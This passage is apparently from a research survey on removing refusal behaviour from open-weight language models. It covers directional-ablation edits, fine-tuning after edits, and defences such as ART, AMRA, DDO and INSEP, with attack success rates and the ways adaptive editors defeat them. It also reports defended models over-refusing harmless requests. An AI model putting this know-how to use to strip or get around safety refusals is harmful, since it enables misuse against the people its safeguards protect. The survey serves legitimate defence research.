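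The edit for Arabic documents is a clear case of releasing what training had already put there. The model used much the same format for pages of prose and pages of tables, but its activations distinguished the two. A linear classifier applied to them ranked a table page above a prose page 98.5% of the time. The agent's edit connected this unused signal to the choice of format.

Reading Arabic handwriting was different, because the model had learned little of the script. The agent calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's preferred token would raise the average probability of the correct token only from 0.269 to 0.30. It tried one edit on the part that connects vision to language, which made reading worse at every level of difficulty. The edit behind the 20% improvement in the table helped the model transcribe more consistently what it could already partly read. Hennara and colleagues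 add that in their earlier work, gradient training on the same kind of data did teach small models to read Arabic.

In mathematics, about two-thirds of the original model's answers hit a 256-token limit, so the agent made the answers shorter. This helped on the practice problems but removed reasoning that the model needed for the harder problems in the final test.

The study fits the sceptical view well, but it covers only one small model and one agent, with two runs per task, and the team did not fine-tune the same model for comparison. A suitable edit may still exist, although a very capable agent working without gradients found nothing close to one.

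### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Hennara and colleagues tested abilities, while other researchers have asked whether a calculated direction can match training even when the model already has everything it needs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen ways of making two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary instructions. It used 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give $3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2$. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a method gains nothing by forcing the concept into gibberish.

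| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | Nothing in the model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a trained low-rank change | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | All weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Weights, through a trained low-rank change | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Activations, along one calculated vector | 0.239 |
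| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations, along one learned feature | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to break activations down into many features, without anyone specifying in advance which concepts they should represent.

A direction can detect a concept very well and still be poor at producing it. The difference of means did poorly at steering, but given one text with the concept and one without, it scored the text with the concept higher about 94% of the time, slightly better than a language model that Wu and colleagues asked directly.

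ReFT-r1 and the difference of means both steer by adding a multiple of one vector, but ReFT-r1, which learns its vector by gradient training, scored more than twice as high. So the simple form of the edit explains only part of the gap, and much of the rest depends on how someone finds the vector. Gradient training does not guarantee a good vector, since another trained vector in the comparison scored 0.026, the lowest of all. Gröger and colleagues' trained vectors matched LoRA on other tasks, which also suggests that adding a vector can achieve more than the usual calculated vectors do.

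In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted the result for sparse autoencoders. They matched features to concepts using user-assigned tags on question-and-answer forum posts, kept only the best matches and chose a strength for each feature separately. Steering then came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, although prompting was still ahead. The comparison favors steering, because the LoRA score came from a different set of concepts and the new labels were simpler. Prompting also improved with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and doubt that it is useful in finished products.

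AxBench is good evidence that steering with a calculated direction is usually less precise than training. It is weaker evidence about whether edits can add abilities, because the success of prompting shows that all the models could already write about the concepts. All the steering also took place at run time rather than through weight edits. Refusal seems to be an unusually easy target, perhaps because safety training had already gathered it into a single signal, while no one had trained the models to do the same for concepts like the Golden Gate Bridge.

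### When the knowledge is missing

If edits only release stored knowledge, they should fail on a model that never learned the relevant facts. Some developers build such models by filtering the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two released biology models as examples. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms such as animals and plants, and ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins.

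Research on language models often uses medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data, token by token, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights on what remained. The largest filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Such a model fails medical questions because it lacks the knowledge to answer them, and there is no refusal for an edit to remove.

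O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, came closest to testing edits on a model of this kind. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on all the data and some on data without text related to biological threats, and tested them on public questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones scored at chance. They then optimised changes to the models' activations to draw out correct answers. With the filtered models, these changes had little success in this format but worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because the models learned tricks for guessing among listed answers.

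The same experiments separate missing knowledge from withheld knowledge. The team applied a post-training defence to an unfiltered model so that it no longer answered the questions. Its knowledge quickly came back after further training on unrelated text, while the filtered models still lacked it. The filtered models could answer when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they were still able to use the facts they lacked.

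Training can supply what filtering took out, if whoever holds the model has the text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, took models of about a billion weights whose training data had been filtered to remove medical text, and fine-tuned them on PubMed, a collection of medical papers. The models needed 0.10 million tokens to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did, or 2.09 million if the developers had also trained them to be bad at medical text during pre-training. It is hard to believe that a model learned medicine from 0.10 million tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Predicting a paper depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly. O'Brien and colleagues tested particular facts, and their filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

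*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that filtering training data durably limits a model's abilities in whole fields of science or engineering, but does not durably limit tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply, or abilities in some narrow scientific topics. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, whereas a tendency can emerge without any particular fact. By the same distinction, direct edits should succeed on tendencies such as refusal, flattery and looping, but not on knowledge such as the medical literature.

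None of these studies applied directional ablation or a merge to a filtered model, so the prediction remains largely untested for weight edits. The activation experiment is the nearest substitute, and a fairly demanding one, because the team optimised the changes instead of calculating them from averages.

### Edits and training on the same model

The evidence so far compares edits and training side by side. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) instead trained models that had already been edited, to find out whether ordinary training would undo the edit. They made two edited versions of each of five assistant models with 3 to 14 billion weights. One edit removed or weakened the refusal direction, and the other amplified a direction for brevity, found by comparing requests with and without an instruction to answer briefly.

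They then trained every edited model in two ways, letting all the weights change. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from a general set of instructions and answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals. Reinforcement learning used a public set of conversations and a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. Neither was meant to reverse the edits. To measure refusal, the team gave each model 100 harmful prompts and had another language model judge the answers. The figures below are the share of those prompts that each model refused.

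| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

The edit cut refusals from 90% to 6% on average. Supervised fine-tuning brought them back to 61%, but after reinforcement learning they were still at 7%. Glass and colleagues express this as preservation, the share of the edit's effect that remains:

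$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{trained}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{edited}}}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning, this is $(0.96 - 0.51)/(0.96 - 0.01) = 0.47$. The average over the five models was 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.98 after reinforcement learning.

The edit still had some effect after the supervised training. After the same training, unedited models refused 94% of the prompts, compared with 61% for the edited ones. In SOLAR, where refusals seemed to recover completely, the unedited version's refusal rate rose from 60% to 79%.

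Brevity survived further training better. The edit shortened answers from an average of 107.8 tokens to 60.7, and they averaged 68.6 tokens after supervised fine-tuning and 59.4 after reinforcement learning. The models differed after supervised fine-tuning. The three Llama models' answers stayed short or became shorter, Qwen3's returned most of the way to their original length, and SOLAR's returned all the way. Reinforcement learning without the edit gave an average of 95.9 tokens, so the short answers came from the edit.

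Glass and colleagues warn against concluding that supervised fine-tuning undoes edits and reinforcement learning does not, because the two runs used different data and settings. The supervised run contained explicit refusals to imitate, and its learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was ten times the rate used for the model in the reinforcement learning run. They think the outcome depends on how strongly the training pushes against the edited behaviour. That would explain why refusal came back more than brevity did, since the supervised data contained refusals but few examples that rewarded long answers. They did not test this explanation by varying the number of refusals.

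### How a behaviour returns while the edit stays

In two measurements, Glass and colleagues found almost no sign that fine-tuning had put the deleted direction back, which would have been the obvious explanation for the recovery.

Their first measure compares how strongly the edited matrices write along the direction before the edit, after it and after training. Suppose the row $r^{\top}W$, which determines how much a matrix writes along $r$ for each input, was originally $(3, 4)$, with length 5. Removing the direction completely makes it $(0, 0)$. If training changes it to $(0.4, -0.3)$, with length 0.5, the matrix has recovered 10% of its original strength along $r$. The average recovery in the experiment was 0.4%, and no run exceeded 2%.

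The other measure counts only changes that restore the original pattern. In the example, the update $(0.4, -0.3)$ is at right angles to $(3, 4)$, so the matrix writes along $r$ again but in response to different inputs, and the reversal is zero. An update of the same length, $(0.3, 0.4)$, would have reversed 10% of the edit. By this measure, training reversed 0.09% of an edit on average and 0.79% at most. Training changed the matrices about three times as much along the steering direction as along a random one, but mostly without restoring what the edit had deleted.

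A behaviour can return in this situation because several steps lie between a harmful request and a refusal, and the edit breaks only one of them. Suppose a harmful request produces an activation of 5 along the refusal direction and 2 along another direction that also represents harm. A later layer multiplies these by 1 and 0, adds the results and triggers a refusal if the total exceeds 3. The total is 5, so the model refuses. The edit reduces the first activation to 0, so the total falls to 0 and the model complies. If training then changes the second multiplier from 0 to 2 and leaves the edited matrices unchanged, the total becomes 4 and the model refuses again.

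Whether the five models recovered in this way is unknown, because Glass and colleagues measured only the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward parts and did not trace the new route. They expect that removing the same direction a second time would no longer work, but they did not test this. Other evidence suggests that the information needed for a new route survives. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that a model can lose much of its refusal while harmful requests can still be identified from its activations. Ordinary fine-tuning, rather than an edit, weakened the refusals in that study, but the separation between recognising harm and acting on it is the same.

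For a holder, this means that an edit may not last through later training, even if a check of the weights shows it intact. But the fine-tuning probably released something too, so the result does not show that training is more powerful in the sceptics' sense. About 260 refusals among a quarter of a million examples are unlikely to have taught the models what refusal is. More likely, the models still had most of what they needed, and a small amount of training was enough to reconnect it. Jain and colleagues, whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, argue that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that it leaves unchanged.

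### Whether release is all that matters

People who worry about misuse have a strong reply to the sceptics, which is that if only refusal prevents a model from using harmful knowledge it already has, victims are no better off because the edit released the ability instead of adding it. The edit also leaves the ability largely intact. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found that removing refusal changed scores on three standard tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction-following by at most one point. Many harmful uses, such as harassment or fraudulent emails, need no rare knowledge.

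I think this reply is right about a holder who wants what the model can already do, but accepting it means accepting the sceptics' main point. If edits can only release what training put there, training limits what they can achieve, and a developer can tighten that limit by leaving knowledge out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring the risk of publishing a model by how much its weights shorten the program that someone would need for a harmful task. If the weights hardly shorten it, publishing them does not make the task easier.

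An experiment could settle most of the remaining dispute. Researchers would train two models that differ only in whether their data included a harmless field, such as medicine, and then train both to decline questions about it. They would try to restore medical answers in each model by a calculated edit, an edit fitted to examples, a merge with a medical model, and ordinary fine-tuning. Every method that uses examples would use the same ones, and the test questions would cover facts that appear in none of them. O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered models that come close to this design, but those models never had assistant training, so they have no trained refusal to remove.

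If the sceptics are right, the calculated edit will restore the answers of the model that knew medicine but will not improve the model that did not. A clear gain in the second model would refute them. The researchers should also record how many bits each method took from outside the model and plot the scores against that number. If fitted edits and fine-tuning fall on the same curve, training is stronger only because it can take in more information. If fine-tuning scores higher with the same number of bits, gradients provide something that the other methods cannot.

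## The view that developers can make a model resist editing

If edits can only release what training left in a model, a developer can guard against them by leaving dangerous knowledge out. Many developers want to keep that knowledge because chemistry and computer security have many ordinary uses, and they rely on refusals instead. Researchers who work on defences against editing think these developers can still make the refusals hard to delete.

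Proponents of this view argue that the usual edit works only if the person editing can measure a signal in the activations and deleting that signal changes what the model does. To resist this edit, a developer can therefore train the model to refuse without the signal, or make the measurement go wrong.

The developer acts once, before release, and everyone else can then study the released weights for as long as they like. The defence also fails if an unprotected copy is in circulation because, as Truong (2026) states in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, someone who has the original weights can edit those instead. The defence therefore can't protect most models already released, and publishing the base model is a problem for any developer who relies on it.

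### Training refusal to survive its own removal

Ordinary safety training does not reward a model for having a backup way to refuse that works without the refusal direction. A developer can give the model one by deleting that direction during training and rewarding the model for refusing anyway.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, call their version of this ReFAT. They measure the direction again every four training steps because activations shift as a model trains. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, instead use a fixed direction, calculated in advance, for their method DeepRefusal, which removes the direction at random during fine-tuning. They wanted a direction that makes the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed, and found that one they kept updating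 was unstable and rarely did both.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the whole edit during training. Each training step measures a refusal direction at every layer, finds the layer where removing it makes harmful text most likely, and makes that edit on a temporary copy of the model. It then calculates how the copy's weights would have to change to make harmful text less likely again, and applies that change to the real model. A separate loss term keeps the unedited model refusing. On a Gemma model with a billion weights, ART reduced the share of harmful requests that the edited model carried out from 93% to 49%. The defended model also refused 11% of harmless instructions, while the original refused none.

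Extended refusal, which Abu Shairah and colleagues proposed in 2025, spreads the refusal over many tokens of a longer answer. The usual calculation uses activations from a single position, so it should capture less of the refusal.

In all four methods, the developer protects the model's refusals, but harmful and harmless requests still produce clearly different activations. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, think this is the weak point, because a person can use the difference to measure a new direction on the defended model, perhaps with other prompts or at another layer. The defence holds only if that direction resembles the ones the developer trained the model to resist.

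### Planting a false signal

Other researchers try to spoil the measurement. Truong's method, AMRA, does this with direct weight edits. With one refusal direction $r$ and a small random vector $a$, which Truong calls an alias, each edited matrix becomes

$$W' = W - r r^{\top} W + a\, r^{\top} W$$

The first two terms are directional ablation, and the last one writes the deleted signal back along $a$. In the earlier example, the output $(5, 10)$ has a component of 11 along $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, and ablation leaves $(-1.6, 1.2)$. If $a = (0.02, -0.01)$, AMRA then adds $11a = (0.22, -0.11)$, which gives $(-1.38, 1.09)$. The stream still carries the information that the request was harmful, but faintly and in an arbitrary direction. Truong then adjusts the matrices that read from the stream so that they respond to $a$ much as they used to respond to $r$.

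The results varied greatly between the two models tested. Truong measured refusal with a score that is higher when a model refuses more. Removing Llama 3 8B's refusal direction lowered its score from 10.0 to 5.7. With AMRA, the score after removal was 7.8, and the model lost about one point on school mathematics. On Gemma 2 9B, AMRA raised the score after removal from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the unedited model's 7.1, and accuracy in mathematics fell from 56% to 34%. Truong tested only one kind of edit and warns that better ways of finding the signal might get past the alias.

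Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal signal where it is and drown it out. Their method, DDO, takes over a few feed-forward units that contribute little to the model. It sets each unit's input weights to detect the refusal direction and its output weights to write a decoy at right angles to that direction. If $a$ is now the size of the refusal signal that the unit detects, then with the strength settings at one, the unit writes the decoy with size

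$$g(a) = \frac{a^2}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

The decoy is about 8.6 when the signal is 3 but only 0.4 when the signal is −3. It therefore appears mainly on harmful requests, so the difference of means will include it.

Suppose the true difference between the two averages is $(3, 4)$, with length 5, and the decoy adds 20 units along $(-0.8, 0.6)$, which is at right angles to it. The measured difference is then

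$$(3, 4) + (-16, 12) = (-13, 16)$$

with a length of about 20.6. Its overlap with the refusal direction is $5/20.6 = 0.24$, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean a right angle. A person who deletes this direction is mostly deleting the decoy.

Muhamed and colleagues prove a general form of this bound and a trade-off. If the developer spreads a total decoy strength $B$ over $k$ directions, the weakest has a strength of at most $B/\sqrt{k}$. With $B = 20$, the developer can have one decoy of strength 20 or four of strength 10. The developer has to guess how many directions people will remove, and preparing for more of them weakens the protection against the simplest edit.

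On Llama 3 8B, DDO reduced compliance with harmful requests after standard removal from 85.1% to 1.8%. It kept the figure below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single processor, and only the decoys are trained. Against a tool that searches automatically for the best weight edit, compliance fell from 88.7% to 18.0%. That is a large improvement, although RepBend, a defence that retrains the model, held the same tool to 1.3%. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the person editing knows about the defence but doesn't have the original weights and will not fine-tune. (This makes the original weights a kind of secret, which the developer has to keep for as long as the defence matters.)

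A decoy can also disturb the model's own computation. *Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by working in pairs of layers. A small trained addition to one layer writes a misleading signal into the stream, and an addition to the next layer cancels its effects. The activations in between are distorted, but later layers receive nearly the original input. Gao and colleagues used an automated tool to search for edits that removed refusals without changing the model much in other ways. The defence raised the lowest refusal rate the tool reached from 16.25% to 71.75%, averaged over four models. When they allowed the tool to change the model more, it got the defended models down to 54%. They tested only the usual difference of means and claim no protection against fine-tuning.

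### Making harmful and harmless requests hard to separate

Brugere and colleagues, who work at the bank JPMorgan Chase, try to remove the signal that the usual calculation measures. They first need a number for how strong it is. Project every activation onto the direction between the two averages. Let $m_H$ and $m_S$ be the mean projections for harmful and harmless (safe) requests, and let $v_H$ and $v_S$ be the variances, which measure how widely the projections spread around those means. The separability is

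$$s = \frac{(m_H - m_S)^2}{v_H + v_S}$$

Suppose two harmful requests project to 6.2 and 8.2, and two harmless ones to 1.2 and 3.2. The means are 7.2 and 2.2, and each variance is 1, so $s = 5^2/(1 + 1) = 12.5$. Shrinking all the activations by the same factor does not lower $s$, because halving them, for example, divides both the numerator and the denominator by four.

To refuse only harmful requests, a model needs activations that differ between harmful and harmless requests. If developers tried to protect refusal by making those activations identical everywhere, the later layers would receive the same input for both kinds of request, and the model would either answer everything or refuse everything. Existing methods of concept erasure, which stop any linear classifier from detecting a concept, would remove refusal for the same reason.

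INSEP therefore removes separability only along the difference of means. A small example shows how the rest can survive. Let two harmful requests have activations $(10, 11)$ and $(-10, -9)$, and two harmless ones $(10, 9)$ and $(-10, -11)$. The averages are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, so the difference of means points along the second coordinate. On that coordinate the harmful requests are at 11 and −9 and the harmless ones at 9 and −11, which gives

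$$s = \frac{(1 - (-1))^2}{100 + 100} = 0.02$$

The signal is almost gone, but subtracting the first coordinate from the second gives 1 for both harmful requests and −1 for both harmless ones, and later layers can still use this difference to separate them.

To train a model towards this state, the program draws a batch of requests and selects the subset that is easiest to separate. It recomputes the direction from that subset, then adjusts a LoRA to reduce separability. Other loss terms keep the model refusing what it used to refuse and answering what it used to answer. Another term trains it to refuse even when someone has already written the opening of a compliant reply.

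On Llama 3.2 1B, the training worked as intended. Before it, a randomly chosen harmful request projected further along the difference of means than a harmless one 99.7% of the time. Afterwards, this happened 48.8% of the time, which is about chance. But the best linear classifier could still tell harmful and harmless requests apart almost perfectly.

This looks like a gap in the defence, so Brugere and colleagues removed the classifier's direction instead. Harm stayed at 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The direction probably tracks what a request is about, because it also separates the requests in the first layer of the untrained model, before any processing that could lead to a refusal.

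### Why low harm can mean a broken model

Researchers usually test these defences by editing the defended model, sending it harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. A model that produces gibberish, refuses everything or never answers the question gets a perfect score on this test. When asked to help with a controversial blog headline, one model trained with ART replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant by "controversial", and it avoided harmful requests in much the same way.

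In their comparison, Brugere and colleagues therefore multiplied three quantities:

$$\text{composite} = (1 - \text{harm}) \times \text{weakest behaviour} \times \text{knowledge kept}$$

The composite score multiplies three factors. The first is 1 minus the average harm, which a classifier scores from 0 to 1. The second is the lowest of three rates: how often the model writes coherent text, addresses the question, and avoids refusing harmless requests. The third is the defended model's score on a general knowledge test divided by the original model's score, capped at 1. On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP had an average harm of 0.075, a lowest rate of 0.936, and no loss of knowledge, so its composite was $0.925 \times 0.936 \times 1 = 0.866$. A model that wrote only gibberish would have no harm, but its composite would be zero because none of its text would be coherent.

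They tested seven defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth writes the start of the model's reply for it. Besides INSEP, ART, ReFAT and AMRA, they included three defences designed for other threats. Representation rerouting trains a model to redirect its internal representations of harmful content, LAT trains it to stay safe when something disturbs its activations, and Booster is meant to resist harmful fine-tuning.

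| Defence | Average harm | Composite, average attack | Composite, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

AMRA had the second-lowest harm score and the lowest composite score. With AMRA, Gemma 2 2B had a harm score of 0.007, but only 17% of its replies addressed the question. With LAT, Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless requests. INSEP had the best average composite score on every model. Each of the other defences scored below the undefended model on at least two of the eight models, and ReFAT did so on five. A developer who picked one of them without testing it could easily have released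 a model worse than the undefended one.

INSEP's lead is large, but its designers also designed the comparison, and some of their choices favour it. They trained every defence themselves with its published default settings. When they tried 100 combinations of settings for each of five defences on Qwen2.5 7B, the best composite score rose from 0.46 to 0.76 for representation rerouting and from 0.42 to 0.74 for AMRA. INSEP's best score was 0.95, so the order at the top stayed the same, but much of its original lead had come from the other defences' poor default settings.

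ReFAT's poor result may have a similar cause. Muhamed and colleagues tested a version of ReFAT that others had released for Llama 3 8B, and only 4.4% of harmful requests succeeded after standard removal. However, that version also refused about 40% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and the automated tool still defeated it. DDO and *Bait-and-Recover* appeared too late for the comparison, so nobody has yet tested them against INSEP under the same conditions.

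It is also unclear how much of INSEP's success comes from its central idea. Brugere and colleagues retrained it on Qwen2.5 7B without the separability term and with randomly chosen prompts, so the model was trained only to refuse and answer as before. The composite fell from 0.88 to 0.69, which is still well above the undefended model's 0.47 and above every other defence at its default settings. More than half of the improvement on this model therefore came from fairly ordinary training.

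### Resisting edits and resisting training

A defence against editing might also be expected to make fine-tuning harder, or the reverse. Two sets of experiments suggest that this rarely happens.

Kuo and colleagues tested whether defences against harmful fine-tuning also protect models from editing. One of these defences, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and rewards the model for staying safe afterwards. Another, SEAM, links harmful learning to ordinary learning, so that training the model for harm also damages its general ability. Simple methods that needed no gradients, including removing the refusal direction, broke both defences. TAR was harder to break, but it had reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68% to 47% before any attack.

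The designers of such defences assume that an attacker has to teach the model something. If the model already has the knowledge, as the sceptics stress, an edit only needs to stop it from refusing, and defences against harmful learning are not designed to prevent that.

Brugere and colleagues ran the opposite test on Llama 3.2 1B. They gave each defended model 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning and compared the resulting harm with that from the worst weight edit. Four of the seven defences were built to resist edits:

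| Defence | Harm after 100 steps of fine-tuning | Harm after the worst edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 0.832 |
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |
| ART | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| AMRA | 0.716 | 0.527 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 |

Fine-tuning made all of them about as harmful as the undefended model. It had the same effect on models with the other three defences, even Booster, which was designed for this threat. The test covers one small model, and Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main comparison partly because it did not distinguish between the defences.

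This difference makes sense because an edit depends on an estimate of its target, which a developer can corrupt or make useless. Fine-tuning needs no such estimate, and its gradient changes any backup mechanism for refusal as readily as the main one. To block fine-tuning, a developer has to make harmful changes to the weights hard to reach or damaging to the model's general abilities, as TAR and SEAM try to do.

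A developer can combine the two kinds of defence. Kuo and colleagues added ART to TAR on Llama 3.1 8B. After fine-tuning, the defended model carried out 43% of harmful requests, compared with 77% for the undefended model. After removal of the refusal direction, it carried out 67%, compared with 99%. ART alone did slightly better against the edit (65%) but did nothing against fine-tuning. A model that carries out two-thirds of harmful requests after an edit that takes little compute is still not well protected. Kuo and colleagues conclude that secure open-weight models will need defences that remove the harmful knowledge itself.

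### Editors who adapt to the defended model

Many of the best results for these defences come from tests that run a standard procedure on a model built to defeat it. Muhamed and colleagues also tested the defences against someone who repeatedly measures and removes directions in the defended model. Every defence weakened, and for the four that held up best on Llama 3 8B, including DDO and ReFAT, the success rate of harmful requests eventually reached between 58% and 75%. By then, some models had also become noticeably worse at ordinary conversation, which makes them less useful to anyone who wants a model without refusals.

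Brugere and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. They did not test attacks that optimise a new direction against the INSEP-trained model. INSEP also works on one direction at a time. If refusal has several dimensions, a developer may need to reduce separability along all of them together, which they have not tried. They know of no weight edit that finds refusal by a nonlinear method, but they expect one to appear. Most of their attacks used prompts from much the same public collections as INSEP's training. On Llama 3.2 1B, they also measured the direction with unrelated prompts, and harm stayed at 0.03. When they let the attacker search more widely for a place to measure the direction, worst-case harm rose to 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. A version of INSEP trained for the wider search reduced it to 0.13. They describe INSEP as making attacks harder and don't claim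 that it makes them impossible.

Whether a higher cost is worth having depends on who pays it. Muhamed and colleagues argue that most removal of refusals relies on public automated tools, and that a defence can raise the cost of using them even though determined attackers can still get past it. They cite an audit by Sokhansanj that found more than 8,600 published models with altered safety behaviour and tens of millions of downloads. But the same audit suggests a weakness in the argument, because most of those users never edited anything. They downloaded a model that someone else had edited. One skilled person who defeats a defence, or who fine-tunes past it, can publish the result for everyone. A defence could still delay that person or leave them with a worse model, and it would do more for the many less popular models that no expert bothers to attack. (Whether ordinary new releases, with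 no special defence, are also becoming harder to edit is a separate dispute.)

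## Whether refusal lies in one direction, and whether newer models are harder to edit

People who remove refusals from open-weight models have reported that the usual edit works less well on recent releases, even those without a special defence. This may be because newer safety training makes refusal depend on several directions, so deleting one is no longer enough. Researchers disagree about how many directions refusal depends on in any model. The first controlled comparison of older and newer releases appeared only in November 2026.

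### Why the number of directions matters

If all of a model's refusals depend on one direction, anyone with the weights can stop them by deleting that direction, and a developer can preserve them by protecting it. If refusals depend on several directions, removing only one should more often fail to stop them. Protecting or disguising only one should also help the developer less, because someone with the weights can attack the others.

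But the number of directions alone does not determine how hard the edit is. Suppose every harmful request produces the activation $(5, 4)$ and the model refuses when the two numbers add up to more than 6. The total is 9, so it refuses. Deleting the first number leaves 4 and deleting the second leaves 5, so although two directions carry refusal, the holder can stop it by deleting either one.

Now suppose half the harmful requests produce $(5, 0)$, the other half produce $(0, 5)$, and harmless requests produce $(0, 0)$. The model refuses when either number exceeds 2. The difference of means is $(2.5, 2.5)$. Removing that direction turns $(5, 0)$ into $(2.5, -2.5)$ and $(0, 5)$ into $(-2.5, 2.5)$, so the model still refuses both. To stop the refusals, the holder has to delete both numbers. Researchers who find several refusal directions therefore need to test whether removing one of them is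 enough.

### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found refusal directions by gradient descent instead of by averaging activations. They trained each direction so that adding it made a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones without changing its other answers. They then trained sets of directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, all at right angles, so that every mixture of them would work too:

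$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i : \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

They call this region a cone. With two directions, it is the quarter of a plane between them. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the directions inside the cone worked poorly, and this happened sooner in the smaller Qwen models. They suggest a wider residual stream has room for more refusal directions.

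Deleting any single direction in the five-dimensional cone is supposed to remove refusal, so the cone's size is not evidence that single-direction edits fail. In this respect, the cone resembles the model with the activation $(5, 4)$.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that refusal is spread over several directions. Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because deleting one in an early layer changes what later layers compute. So Wollschläger and colleagues trained directions such that deleting one left the strength of the others unchanged throughout the model. They found several, although each new one removed refusal less well than the last. In a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, removing more of these directions together produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more worked better than removing the usual difference-of-means direction.

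The team trained all of these directions towards the same example answers, which they had generated using the difference of means. They acknowledge that this may have kept the directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms. Gradient descent might also find directions that a model never uses in practice. To check this, they searched for text that would weaken one of the independent directions when added to a prompt. The text they found got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, so a prompt can at least affect that direction.

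### Several directions close together

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, argue that refusal occupies a curved region of activation space, which several similar directions describe better than one. They therefore think it is a mistake to require the directions to be at right angles. They edited eight models and counted how many of 159 harmful requests each carried out. For comparison, they also tested removing either a single calculated direction or a single direction trained by Wollschläger and colleagues' method.

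| Model | One calculated direction | One trained direction | Several directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 1% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 32% | 88% |
| Qwen 7B | 81% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen 14B | 75% | 46% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88% | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 76% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 92% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B with a jailbreak defence | 5% | 1% | 26% |

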